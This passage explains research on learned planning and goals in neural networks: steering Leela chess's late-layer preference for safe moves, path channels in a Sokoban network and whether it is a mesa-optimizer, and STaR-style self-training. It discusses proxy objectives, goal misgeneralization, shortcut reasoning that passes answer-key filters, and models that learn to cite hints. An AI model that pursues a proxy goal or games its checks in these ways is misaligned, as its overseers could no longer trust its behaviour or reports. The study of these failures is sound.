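which is the average change in c if the layer's policy chooses the move. Suppose a layer gives 0.8 to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 0.2 to one that lowers it by 30. The result is 8 − 6 = 2, a slight preference for king safety.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

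The researchers then changed this preference directly. For each term, they found the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that term, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added or subtracted a fixed amount of this direction at every square in one layer. The best setting weakened the layer 13 policy's preference for reducing the opponent's threats.

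On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the strength fixed at its best value, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had played no part in choosing the setting. Random directions helped much less.

With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles for which no layer had found the answer, so steering does more than restore lost solutions. This suggests that it makes the network play more aggressively overall, which helps because puzzle solutions are usually aggressive. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

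Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the terms work only as proxies for such moves. Terms that distinguish these moves better tend to steer better (the correlation is 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles), but three of the four safety terms steer better than this relationship predicts.

They also steered the network at layer 2 and tracked the correct move through the later layers. Steering recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In these, the intermediate layers changed little, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds came in the last layer. This is good evidence that the steering weakens the late shift toward safe moves, though it may also have other effects.

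### What the value head and the search prefer

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy's move. The two heads don't necessarily contradict each other, because their outputs come from different inputs. The policy receives the puzzle position, but to get the value head's two estimates, the researchers had to play each move and run the whole network again on the resulting position.

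On the puzzle position itself, the value head misses the win too.

| Value head's estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Chance of winning after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The low estimate before the move fits the policy's own behavior. The value head estimates how the game will go if this policy plays it, and this policy usually misses the winning move. The value of a position under a policy should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues calculated this average for the forgotten puzzles and got a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move accounts for more than half of that 23.0%, but the total is low because the policy gives the move a mean probability of only 16.9%.

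A search can correct the mistake because it tries the move and evaluates the resulting position. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training version of Leela's search on each forgotten puzzle to see what target it would produce. On average, the correct move got 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 was closer to this target than the final output was.

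The positions probably never occurred in training. If they had, the loss would have pushed the policy toward the correct move, so the failure does not come from a training target that rewards safe play in them.

With search running, Leela solves forgotten puzzles given enough simulations, but it needs more simulations when its prior is the final policy than when its prior is the policy from layer 13. The final policy is the better prior on puzzles that the network already solves.

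### Habit, proxy or limit

These results allow at least three explanations of why the policy plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues favor the explanation that the network learned a preference for safe moves that generalized badly. Giving up a piece is a mistake in most chess positions, so a network that shifts probability toward safe moves will usually match the search better. Puzzles are unusual because the sacrifice works. This explains why the last layer improves play in general but loses the solutions to thousands of puzzles, and why reducing the preference for safe moves recovers many solutions but loses others.

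Alternatively, the network might have safety as a proxy objective and choose moves that achieve it. Someone who saw only the forgotten puzzles might describe the policy's behavioral objective as winning without taking risks. But safety would be a mesa-objective only if the network internally used it as a standard for comparing options.

The steering experiment does not show this. The researchers calculated the safety scores outside the network, using Stockfish's formulas, and looked only one move ahead. They then chose the direction that changes the output's average score. Such a direction would exist whether the network rates the safety of each outcome or has a bias against certain kinds of move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and say they cannot describe how the network implements the preference.

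The value head also shows no evidence of a safety goal. In CoinRun, the critic assigned high value to the wall instead of the coin, whereas Leela's value head usually rates the position after a sacrifice as winning. The policy then continues the attack, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers selected puzzles in which it would. A better test of a proxy objective would use positions where the only move that makes the king safe is unusual and loses the game. A network with a safety objective should find such moves, while one with a habit of playing quiet moves should often miss them.

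The remaining explanation is a computational limit. The network has 15 layers for every position, however difficult, and information about the third move reaches the first move's square only around layer 12. That leaves few layers to work out whether the sacrifice wins. The value head's low estimate before the move suggests that the network often fails to work this out, and the probe's lower accuracy suggests that the network's information about the winning line is less clear.

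But a lack of computation cannot be the whole explanation. The steering adds the same numbers to the activations in every position, so it supplies no information about individual puzzles. Yet it makes the correct move the top choice in 71.7% of cases, so the network must already have had enough information to distinguish that move from the other aggressive ones.

The network's preference for safe moves and its limited look-ahead may work together. If look-ahead leaves a sacrifice promising but uncertain, the preference can tip the choice toward a safer move, which in ordinary games would usually be correct. This seems the best account of the evidence so far. Training deeper networks could test it, since they should forget fewer puzzles if the limit matters. Adding some forgotten puzzles to the training data could show how easily the preference changes.

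Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks with 10 or 15 layers, but ran the steering and look-ahead tests on only one. All current Leela networks also use the same uncommon arrangement of rescaling steps, so the researchers cannot tell whether the late override is a feature of chess, of this kind of transformer or of neural networks in general.

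## Planning learned without a search teacher in Sokoban

Leela's policy network learned by imitating searches, so its ability to look ahead may come from them. A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate. Researchers have worked out much of its planning method, in more detail than for the chess network. They also claim that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer.

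### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8×8 squares.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design to test whether a network could learn to plan without a model of the game or a built-in search procedure. The network has three layers, each with a memory for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, for nine layers of computation, and it carries its memory over to the next move. Each layer applies the same small set of weights at every square, so information travels mostly from a square to its neighbors.

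The network outputs a policy and a value estimate and, like the CoinRun agent, learns both by an actor-critic method. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. An agent with a built-in procedure for simulating the future solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They asked whether the network handled new levels, learned from little data and improved when it had more time to compute. It did, but a network might do all three without comparing any plans.

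In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released a copy with about 1.28 million parameters so that others could examine it. Training took two billion steps on 900,000 levels. The network received +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one, −0.1 for every step and +10 for solving the level. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without removing a box from a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

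### Walking in circles

The network often begins a level by walking in a circle without touching a box. This leaves the puzzle unchanged, but each extra step gives the network another nine layers of computation, much as writing more text gives a reasoning model more computation. A four-step circle reduces the reward by 0.4 and solving a level adds 10, so the circle increases expected reward if it raises the chance of a solution by more than 4 percentage points.

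In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circles serve this purpose by giving the network *thinking steps*, in which they showed it the same position repeatedly and ignored the moves it chose. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7% and removed about 75% of the circles that would have begun in the first five steps. In another test, when the network was about to walk a circle, they instead gave it as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. This removed 82% of circles.

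Extra computation mainly keeps the network from pushing boxes too soon. The network solves some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it puts the first box in these levels on a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes.

The researchers also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often these networks stood still instead of walking, while the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training favored the delay itself. It doesn't show that the trained network represents the penalty, because they changed the reward during training.

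The team's forum post, also titled *Pacing Outside the Box*, already called the network a mesa-optimizer. One commenter pointed out that the 2019 definition requires an internal search, and asked whether the network might instead use the extra time to process the current position more thoroughly, as a deeper network would. The network's behavior alone cannot show whether it is searching or only processing the position more thoroughly.

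### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a separately trained network of the same design. They reasoned that a plan in Sokoban could consist of a direction for each square. For boxes, this is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square. For the player, it is the side from which the player will next step onto the square. In either case, the value is "never" if the move won't happen.

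Linear probes predicted these directions from the network's activations at a single square far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had computed the directions itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time. In some levels, the network first represented an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

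Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a longer alternative. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long route to the activations at its start. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

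| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore influence what the network does. The experiment provides less evidence about how the network chooses between plans, because it changes a plan directly, not the standard for comparing plans. As evidence that the network evaluates plans, Bush and colleagues rely mainly on examples in which a plan improved.

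Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They found a plan that affected the network's moves, but a probe for the value of each plan failed. The levels that benefited from more thinking steps were not those where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best.

### How routes grow, compete and retreat

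Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) changed that conclusion in *Interpreting learned search*, which examined the weights of the 2024 network as well as its activations. The study appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The network's layers have 96 *channels* in total, and each channel stores one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found 59 that store routes, which they call *path channels*. In a "box down" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means a box there will go down. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan to push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down from the same square.

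The planning process has four parts:

1. **Starting routes.** The first layers of the network mark short pieces of route at the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. **Extending them.** Learned weights copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, or make the route turn. Some weights extend routes forward from a box, and others extend them backward from a target. They act as a *transition model*, a representation of what each action leads to, because they place the route where a push would take the box.
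3. **Choosing between them.** The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square. If a box can go down or right, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other.
4. **Backtracking.** A route that runs into a wall gets a negative activation there. The weights that extend routes also spread this negative activation back along the route, weakening it until another one can replace it.

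In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network at first represented both routes with similar strength. Its weights reinforced "down" slightly more than "right", and within a few steps only the down-first route remained. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The researchers tested backtracking on a larger level in which a route from the target ran up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. Normally, the negative activation spread back to the last junction and the network found a working route. When they made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They made the same change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a route had faded next to a negative activation. This stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in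 the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses.

Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layer of the chess network Leela can override a solution found by look-ahead, so we should check that this process determines the Sokoban network's moves. The evidence that it does is fairly strong. Changing the box and player channels produced the intended change of move in 88.1% of cases. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

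The process also explains some of the network's failures. The network cannot solve simple zigzag levels that are 16×16 or larger, however much computation time it gets, because activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the routes by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25×25.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed path channels and similar extension weights, and most showed the same competition between directions. The result therefore isn't an accident of one training run, but it may depend on the design, since a network with a memory for each square is well suited to drawing routes on a grid. The explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches between boxes. They also found that moving the player by one square can change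 the plan for no apparent reason.

### The claim that it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues say that this network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment, and that their work settles whether such mesa-optimizers exist. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both an internal search and an internal objective that guides the search.

The network does seem to search. It represents competing routes at the same time, extends them according to the rules of movement, drops some and selects one. Unlike AlphaZero, it plans for each box separately, doesn't represent the whole board as it would be after several pushes, and keeps a separate version of the plan in each layer. But the definition of search doesn't require a tree or complete plans. This also answers the commenter's question, since the network uses at least part of its extra time to extend and revise routes.

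The objective is harder to find in the Sokoban network than in AlphaZero. AlphaZero represents a move and its value as separate numbers, so a programmer could replace the evaluator and keep the search. The Sokoban network uses one activation to represent both that a route crosses a square and how strong that route is relative to the alternatives. Calling this activation a score may be circular, because the network selects the strongest route by construction, just as any policy network selects the move with the highest output.

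The source of the activations keeps the claim from being circular. Targets contribute positive activations and walls negative ones, and both spread along the route to the box, so a route's strength at the box depends partly on where the route leads. This means the network evaluates consequences, and the look-ahead experiments on Leela did not identify such an evaluation. The standard seems to be roughly that a route should connect a box to a target without hitting a wall.

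A route's strength also depends on factors unrelated to its outcome, such as the preference for "down" over "right". Straight routes also gain strength faster than routes with turns. The slides for the researchers' conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list the plans and the transition model as identified, along with "sort of a value function". That description seems right. The network is a mesa-optimizer if a mixture of goal signals and built-in biases counts as an explicitly represented objective. If the objective must be readable separately from the plans, nobody has shown yet that this network has one.

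### Whether it pursues something other than the reward

Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the network's values differ harmlessly from its reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a long route should be worth less than a short one, but the activations don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because routes grow one square at a time and the shorter one connects first, then suppresses the other.

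They demonstrated this on a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route to the target. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

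This shows that the preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow. It is weaker evidence that the network has a different objective, because the researchers had to put half-finished routes into its memory. In ordinary play, the same process usually saves steps, as the reward requires. The network could have a good heuristic for finding routes with few steps and no goal that conflicts with the reward.

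The network may also represent the penalty for steps in its value output. The researchers think this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would measure the plan's length. If so, the value output accounts for length, but the competition between routes does not. The value and policy outputs would then reflect different standards, as in CoinRun, and only the policy chooses the moves.

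A better test would be a level where the two standards favor different routes without any editing. Since straight routes gain strength faster, the level could offer a short route with many turns and a longer, straighter one. If the network regularly took the longer route, even with time to compute before moving, its selection standard would conflict with the reward in normal play. This would still look more like a flaw in its search than a different goal, since the box would end up on the same target.

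To test whether a network has learned a different goal from the intended one, researchers could adapt the CoinRun experiment by training it on levels where every target is next to a wall, then testing it with targets in the open. The path channels would help them tell a wrong goal from a habit. If backward routes started from empty squares beside walls, and the network pushed boxes there while avoiding dead ends, it would be searching for ways to reach the wrong goal. If it pushed boxes toward walls without a planned route, it would have learned a habit.

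A further test would be to add the network's internal signal for a target to an ordinary square. This seems feasible because Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly mark targets. If the network then planned a complete route to that square, including detours it had never needed before, the signal would be working as a replaceable goal. Experiments so far have mostly edited the routes instead.

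Even then, the Sokoban network could pursue only a narrow range of goals. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about the work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that can connect any two marked points in a maze. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network has to handle several boxes and pushes that cannot be undone, but its known mechanism may still be able to pursue only goals that differ in which squares count as targets.

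## How self-taught reasoning trains a model on its own successful answers

The Sokoban network plans in its activations, so researchers had to use probes and edit its weights to follow what it was doing. A language model can write its intermediate steps as text, and self-taught reasoning trains the model on that text. The original method needs only problems with known answers and a model that sometimes solves them.

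### The STaR loop

Zelikman and colleagues start with a pre-trained language model, thousands of problems with answers, and about ten problems for which people have also written out the reasoning, or *rationale*. Each round of STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner) has four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new problem, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. The program compares the answer with the answer key and keeps the rationale if they match.
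3. For each problem the model got wrong, the program asks again with the correct answer marked as a hint. If the new rationale ends in that answer, the program stores it without the hint, as if the model had reasoned unaided. This step is called *rationalization*.
4. The program fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on everything it kept. The resulting model writes the rationales in the next round.

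Nobody checks the rationales themselves, so the method assumes that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is better, on average, than reasoning that does not.

Without the hints, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so it stops improving once it solves no new ones. Many later versions sample several attempts per problem instead of giving hints. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), some also keep training the latest model, whereas STaR restarts from the original model each round to avoid overfitting.

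### The loss and the policy gradient

Suppose the program keeps a rationale r and answer y for problem x. Fine-tuning reduces

−log p(r, y | x) = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the rationale and then the answer. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model to continue a text. It gives every token the same weight, whether or not it helped to produce the answer.

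Zelikman and colleagues derive the link to reinforcement learning from the expected total reward, J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)]. Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct one, 1(ŷ = y) is the reward of 1 or 0, and the sum runs over the problems. The derivative of a probability p is p times the derivative of log p, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

A failed attempt contributes zero to the gradient, which has the same effect as discarding it. A successful attempt contributes the gradient of its own log probability, the same gradient that fine-tuning follows. Training lowers the probability of a failed attempt only indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible texts must sum to 1.

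STaR only approximates this gradient. It takes the most likely token at each point instead of sampling, and it makes several updates on the same batch of texts. The rationales written with hints also come from a different distribution, because their prompts included the answer.

The answer key affects training only by determining which texts enter the training set. Any other grader that accepted the same texts would therefore produce the same model, just as two evaluators that yield the same visit distributions produce the same chess policy.

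### Results in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Before training, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, and one round with hints raised that to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of numbers with up to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers without rationales.

They also tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight calculations.

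| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The GSM8K scores are very low by current standards, and hints hardly changed them. The experiments matter now because they showed that a model starting from a handful of human examples could improve by training on its own reasoning.

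The rationales seem to have improved too. On questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, 20 crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the new rationale above the old one. They also preferred the model's rationales to human ones, but the human set was poor, with one sentence about rivers and valleys appearing more than 400 times.

### When the loop fails

The starting model has to do better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

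Bad reasoning is also more likely to pass the filter when the correct answer is easy to guess. A wrong step in a long addition almost always leads to a wrong sum, so the answer key filters out most bad reasoning. On a five-option question, however, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time, and a crude rule such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question succeeds about 30% of the time. With only two options, half of all random guesses pass. Zelikman and colleagues leave open how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases.

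Poor reasoning can get through when the final answer is correct. In one example, the question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home. The model correctly answered that it would be at a tree, but its reasoning included the statement that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but does not support the answer.

At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, the model more often reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and in arithmetic its written working eventually became meaningless.

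A model trained with hints can also learn to rely on them. In one experiment where training included some hinted examples, the model argued that a man was waiting at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, a train station. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a newer STaR variant. The model often justified an answer by pointing out that the prompt had provided it, so the researchers added a second language model to reject rationales that did not read like independent analysis.

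### Learning a result and learning a trace

STaR has the same roles as the expert iteration loop used for Hex, but different things fill them.

| Role | Expert iteration in Hex | STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice | Policy network | Language model |
| Expert | Tree search guided by the apprentice | Attempts by the model, plus a filter |
| Evaluator | Results of simulated games, later also a value network | Answer key |
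| Training target | Chosen move or visit distribution | Text of a successful attempt |

The original version of STaR has a weak expert. The model makes one unaided attempt at each problem, and if the answer is wrong, the filter can only leave the problem out. The improvement has to come from hints and from generalizing what worked on one problem to others. Repeated sampling gives a stronger expert. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 16 independent attempts include at least one correct solution about 81% of the time.

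The larger difference is in what the apprentice learns. AlphaZero's policy learns only the result of a search and can then choose a move in one pass. STaR's model learns the text, or *trace*, that led to the result, so it writes a new trace before answering each new problem. Training makes this intermediate reasoning more reliable but does not remove it.

The program compares attempts with the answer key and discards the failures, but the traces it keeps don't show this selection. A model trained on them learns to write a successful attempt rather than to generate several and choose among them. It could learn to try, check and retry only if some of the traces already contained those steps.

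However, a trace can include an explicit criterion for a choice, which a visit distribution cannot. Most of the CommonsenseQA rationales begin with a requirement for the answer, such as that it must be a place where grocery items go before checkout, and then name an option that fits. People wrote this format into the worked examples. But the squirrel rationale shows that the stated criterion need not explain the choice. To find out whether the model uses the criterion, researchers would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

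### What the filter selects

A small example shows how the answer key affects different ways of reasoning. Suppose a model uses sound reasoning in 20% of attempts and gets the right answer in 90% of those. In another 30%, it uses a shortcut, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, and gets the right answer in half of those. The other 50% are all wrong.

Out of 100 attempts, the filter keeps 18 with sound reasoning and 15 with the shortcut. If the next model reproduces these proportions exactly, it uses the shortcut 15/33 = 45% of the time. In general, each method's new share is its old share multiplied by its accuracy and divided by the model's overall accuracy.

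| Round | Sound reasoning | Shortcut | Always wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 77% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 82% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 85% |

The shortcut becomes more common at first because it is more accurate than the average attempt. Once the hopeless attempts are gone, it is less accurate than average and starts to become less common. Stopping after one round would leave a model that is far more accurate than before but relies more on the shortcut.

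Now suppose the shortcut and sound reasoning are each right 90% of the time in training. The filter keeps 18 sound attempts and 27 shortcuts, so the shortcut's share is 60%. It stays there in every later round because both methods pass the filter equally often. Accuracy is 90% in training but drops to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% on new problems where the shortcut always fails.

The shortcut can also persist when it is less accurate overall. Suppose it always works on half of the problems and never on the rest, and the model can tell the two groups apart. On the half where it works, it is more accurate than sound reasoning, so its share there rises from 30% to 63% after one round and 65% after two. The filter removes it only from the other half.

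*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a real case similar to the equal-accuracy example, involving reward models, which are language models that judge other models' answers. Training that rewarded only correct verdicts achieved nearly the same outcome reward as training that also rewarded good reasons. But the models trained on verdicts alone stopped doing laborious checks, such as locating the exact error, and relied on superficial cues. The filtering example predicts only that such cues would persist, not that they would spread, so something else must have favored them. They may be easier to produce consistently.

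### When wrong steps disappear

The example treats a line of reasoning as a single unit. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, analyze its steps separately. They assume that each step has M possible outcomes, only one of them right, and that the model picks the right one with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M. If δ is 0, the model is guessing, and as δ approaches 1, its probability of being right approaches 1.

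They prove that if δ is above 0 at every step, it rises toward 1 over repeated rounds. The loop also works if the model guesses randomly at exactly one step, because the other steps connect that guess to the final answer. With two guessed steps it makes no progress, because each guess breaks the connection between the other one and the answer. A correct answer is then no evidence that either guess was right.

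For two steps with two outcomes each, the new value for both is

δ_new = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂)

If both start at 0.5, the model gets each step right 75% of the time. After one round δ is 0.8, or 90% accuracy per step, and after another it is 0.976, or about 99%. The share of kept solutions with a wrong intermediate step falls from 10% in the first round to 1.2% in the second, even though the grader never checks that step. A wrong step passes only if a second mistake cancels it, and such pairs of mistakes become rarer as the model improves.

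The proof requires each step to depend only on the one before it, while a language model can read everything written so far. Chang and colleagues show that this difference matters. Suppose the model is given 1 + 2 + 3, writes 4 + 3 as its middle step, and still gives the correct answer, 6. The filter keeps only solutions that end in 6, whatever their middle step, so a model that can read the original question may learn to write 6 even after a wrong step. All its solutions then pass the filter, and the 10% with a wrong middle step stay in the training data permanently.

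Chang and colleagues argue that real models come close to meeting the condition because they rely mostly on recent steps. This is plausible for long calculations, but less so for questions like those in CommonsenseQA, where a model can often guess the answer from the question and then write reasoning that leads up to it.

Their experiments do not settle this, because they restricted three small language models to reading only the previous step. On tasks such as converting numbers to binary, accuracy roughly followed the theory but rose faster. Like the filtering example, the theory assumes that a model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, but the trained models gave extra probability to the most common steps.

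In the filtering example, the same tendency would remove the shortcut sooner, because sound reasoning already makes up 55% of the first kept set. If the shortcut had started at 40% instead of 30%, it would make up 53% of that set, and the tendency would favor it instead. A model's starting habits can therefore affect which method it ends up using, even when one method is much more accurate.

One remedy is to grade the reasoning as well. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) proposes keeping a solution only if the answer is correct and the reasoning passes an automatic check for problems such as arithmetic slips and inconsistent values. This check would catch the 4 + 3 example, but it would be harder to apply to the squirrel rationale, which contains no false statement.

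### Restoring the evaluator and the search

STaR has no learned evaluator, so once training ends, nothing ranks the model's solutions. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a learned evaluator, called a *verifier*. In each of three rounds, a generator model writes 16 solutions per problem. The correct solutions train the next generator, as in STaR, and the verifier trains on both correct and incorrect solutions.

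The verifier is also a language model. It starts from a copy G of the generator that has been through only ordinary fine-tuning, and it learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Its score for a solution y is

s(y) = β log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)]

where V is the verifier's probability for the text and β controls how far it may move from G. The loss, −log σ(s(correct) − s(incorrect)), falls as the gap between the two scores grows. Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After training, the generator writes many candidates, and the program returns the one to which the verifier gives the highest probability.

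With Llama 2 models, this improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming, compared with self-training alone or a verifier trained without the loop. The verifier was a poor generator, and its ability to write solutions started to decline after a small number of updates, while its ability to rank them kept improving. Evaluating solutions and producing them were therefore separate abilities even in networks of the same design, just as the value estimate and the policy were separate in several of the game-playing systems.

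When V-STaR uses its verifier, it is a simple optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it generates options and picks the one with the highest score. The comparison happens outside the generator, and the score is a learned estimate of correctness. Generating more than 16 candidates helped little, and above 64 the verifier's advantage over taking the most common answer began to shrink. This may be because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly.

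On one programming task, Hosseini and colleagues tried training on only the correct solutions that the verifier ranked highest, but this brought no substantial gain. Checking against the answer key had already removed the incorrect solutions, so the verifier had less to add than at test time, when no key is available.

V-STaR's verifier ranks finished solutions, whereas AlphaZero's value network also evaluates unfinished games. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to AlphaZero by running a Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps, guided by a model that scores individual steps. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains that each step combines an explanation with Python code, which the program runs as a check. After four rounds on 747,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 53.3% on AIME, a harder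 contest for high-school students.

Guan and colleagues still train the policy on traces, in this case step-by-step solutions that the search has verified, rather than on a visit distribution over possible next steps. They also use the search at test time, so the scores do not show how much of the search's benefit the policy has learned. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) also combines a language model with tree search and a value model, and uses the value model to choose between partial solutions instead of relying only on the policy's probabilities.

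### The cost in calibration

Training a model only on its successes gives it no examples of failed solutions labeled as failures. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the model overconfident. To measure confidence, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then group the answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The resulting *calibration error* is 0 when accuracy matches confidence at every level, so that, for example, the model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

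The paper's method, EPICAR, trains the model to solve problems as STaR does, and also to answer the yes-or-no question about both correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives calibration errors on MATH.

| Model | Before training | STaR | EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
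| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Training a model on its own successes can make it overconfident, but doesn't always. Yeom and colleagues say that STaR consistently worsens calibration, but calibration error rose sharply for only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, and changed little for the other five. Even Qwen-3-4B became better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones. On GSM8K, which was not part of its training, STaR reduced the model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099.

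EPICAR had a lower error than STaR on the four larger models and a higher error on the two smallest. EPICAR puts an evaluator in the same network as the policy, whereas V-STaR uses a separate one. Its training doesn't require the model to use this evaluation while writing a solution. Yeom and colleagues instead sample several solutions and use the evaluation to weight each one's vote by the model's confidence. With this weighting, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 10 samples to match STaR's result with 30.

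## Reasoning models and AlphaZero compared part by part

STaR trains a model only on its successful attempts. DeepSeek-R1 also learns from its failures, through reinforcement learning that checks its answers against the same kind of answer key. R1 is the best case to compare with AlphaZero because its training method is published, whereas leading laboratories do not publish theirs in full. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in *Nature*. The method has also spread, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among people who train language models by reinforcement learning.

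### How DeepSeek trained R1

The simplest version is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. Each update to its weights has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Every response contains a chain of reasoning and then an answer.
2. A rule-based grader scores each response. It compares a mathematical answer with the answer key, or runs a program on test cases. It also adds a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.
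3. The training program compares each response with the others to the same question and calculates its *advantage*.
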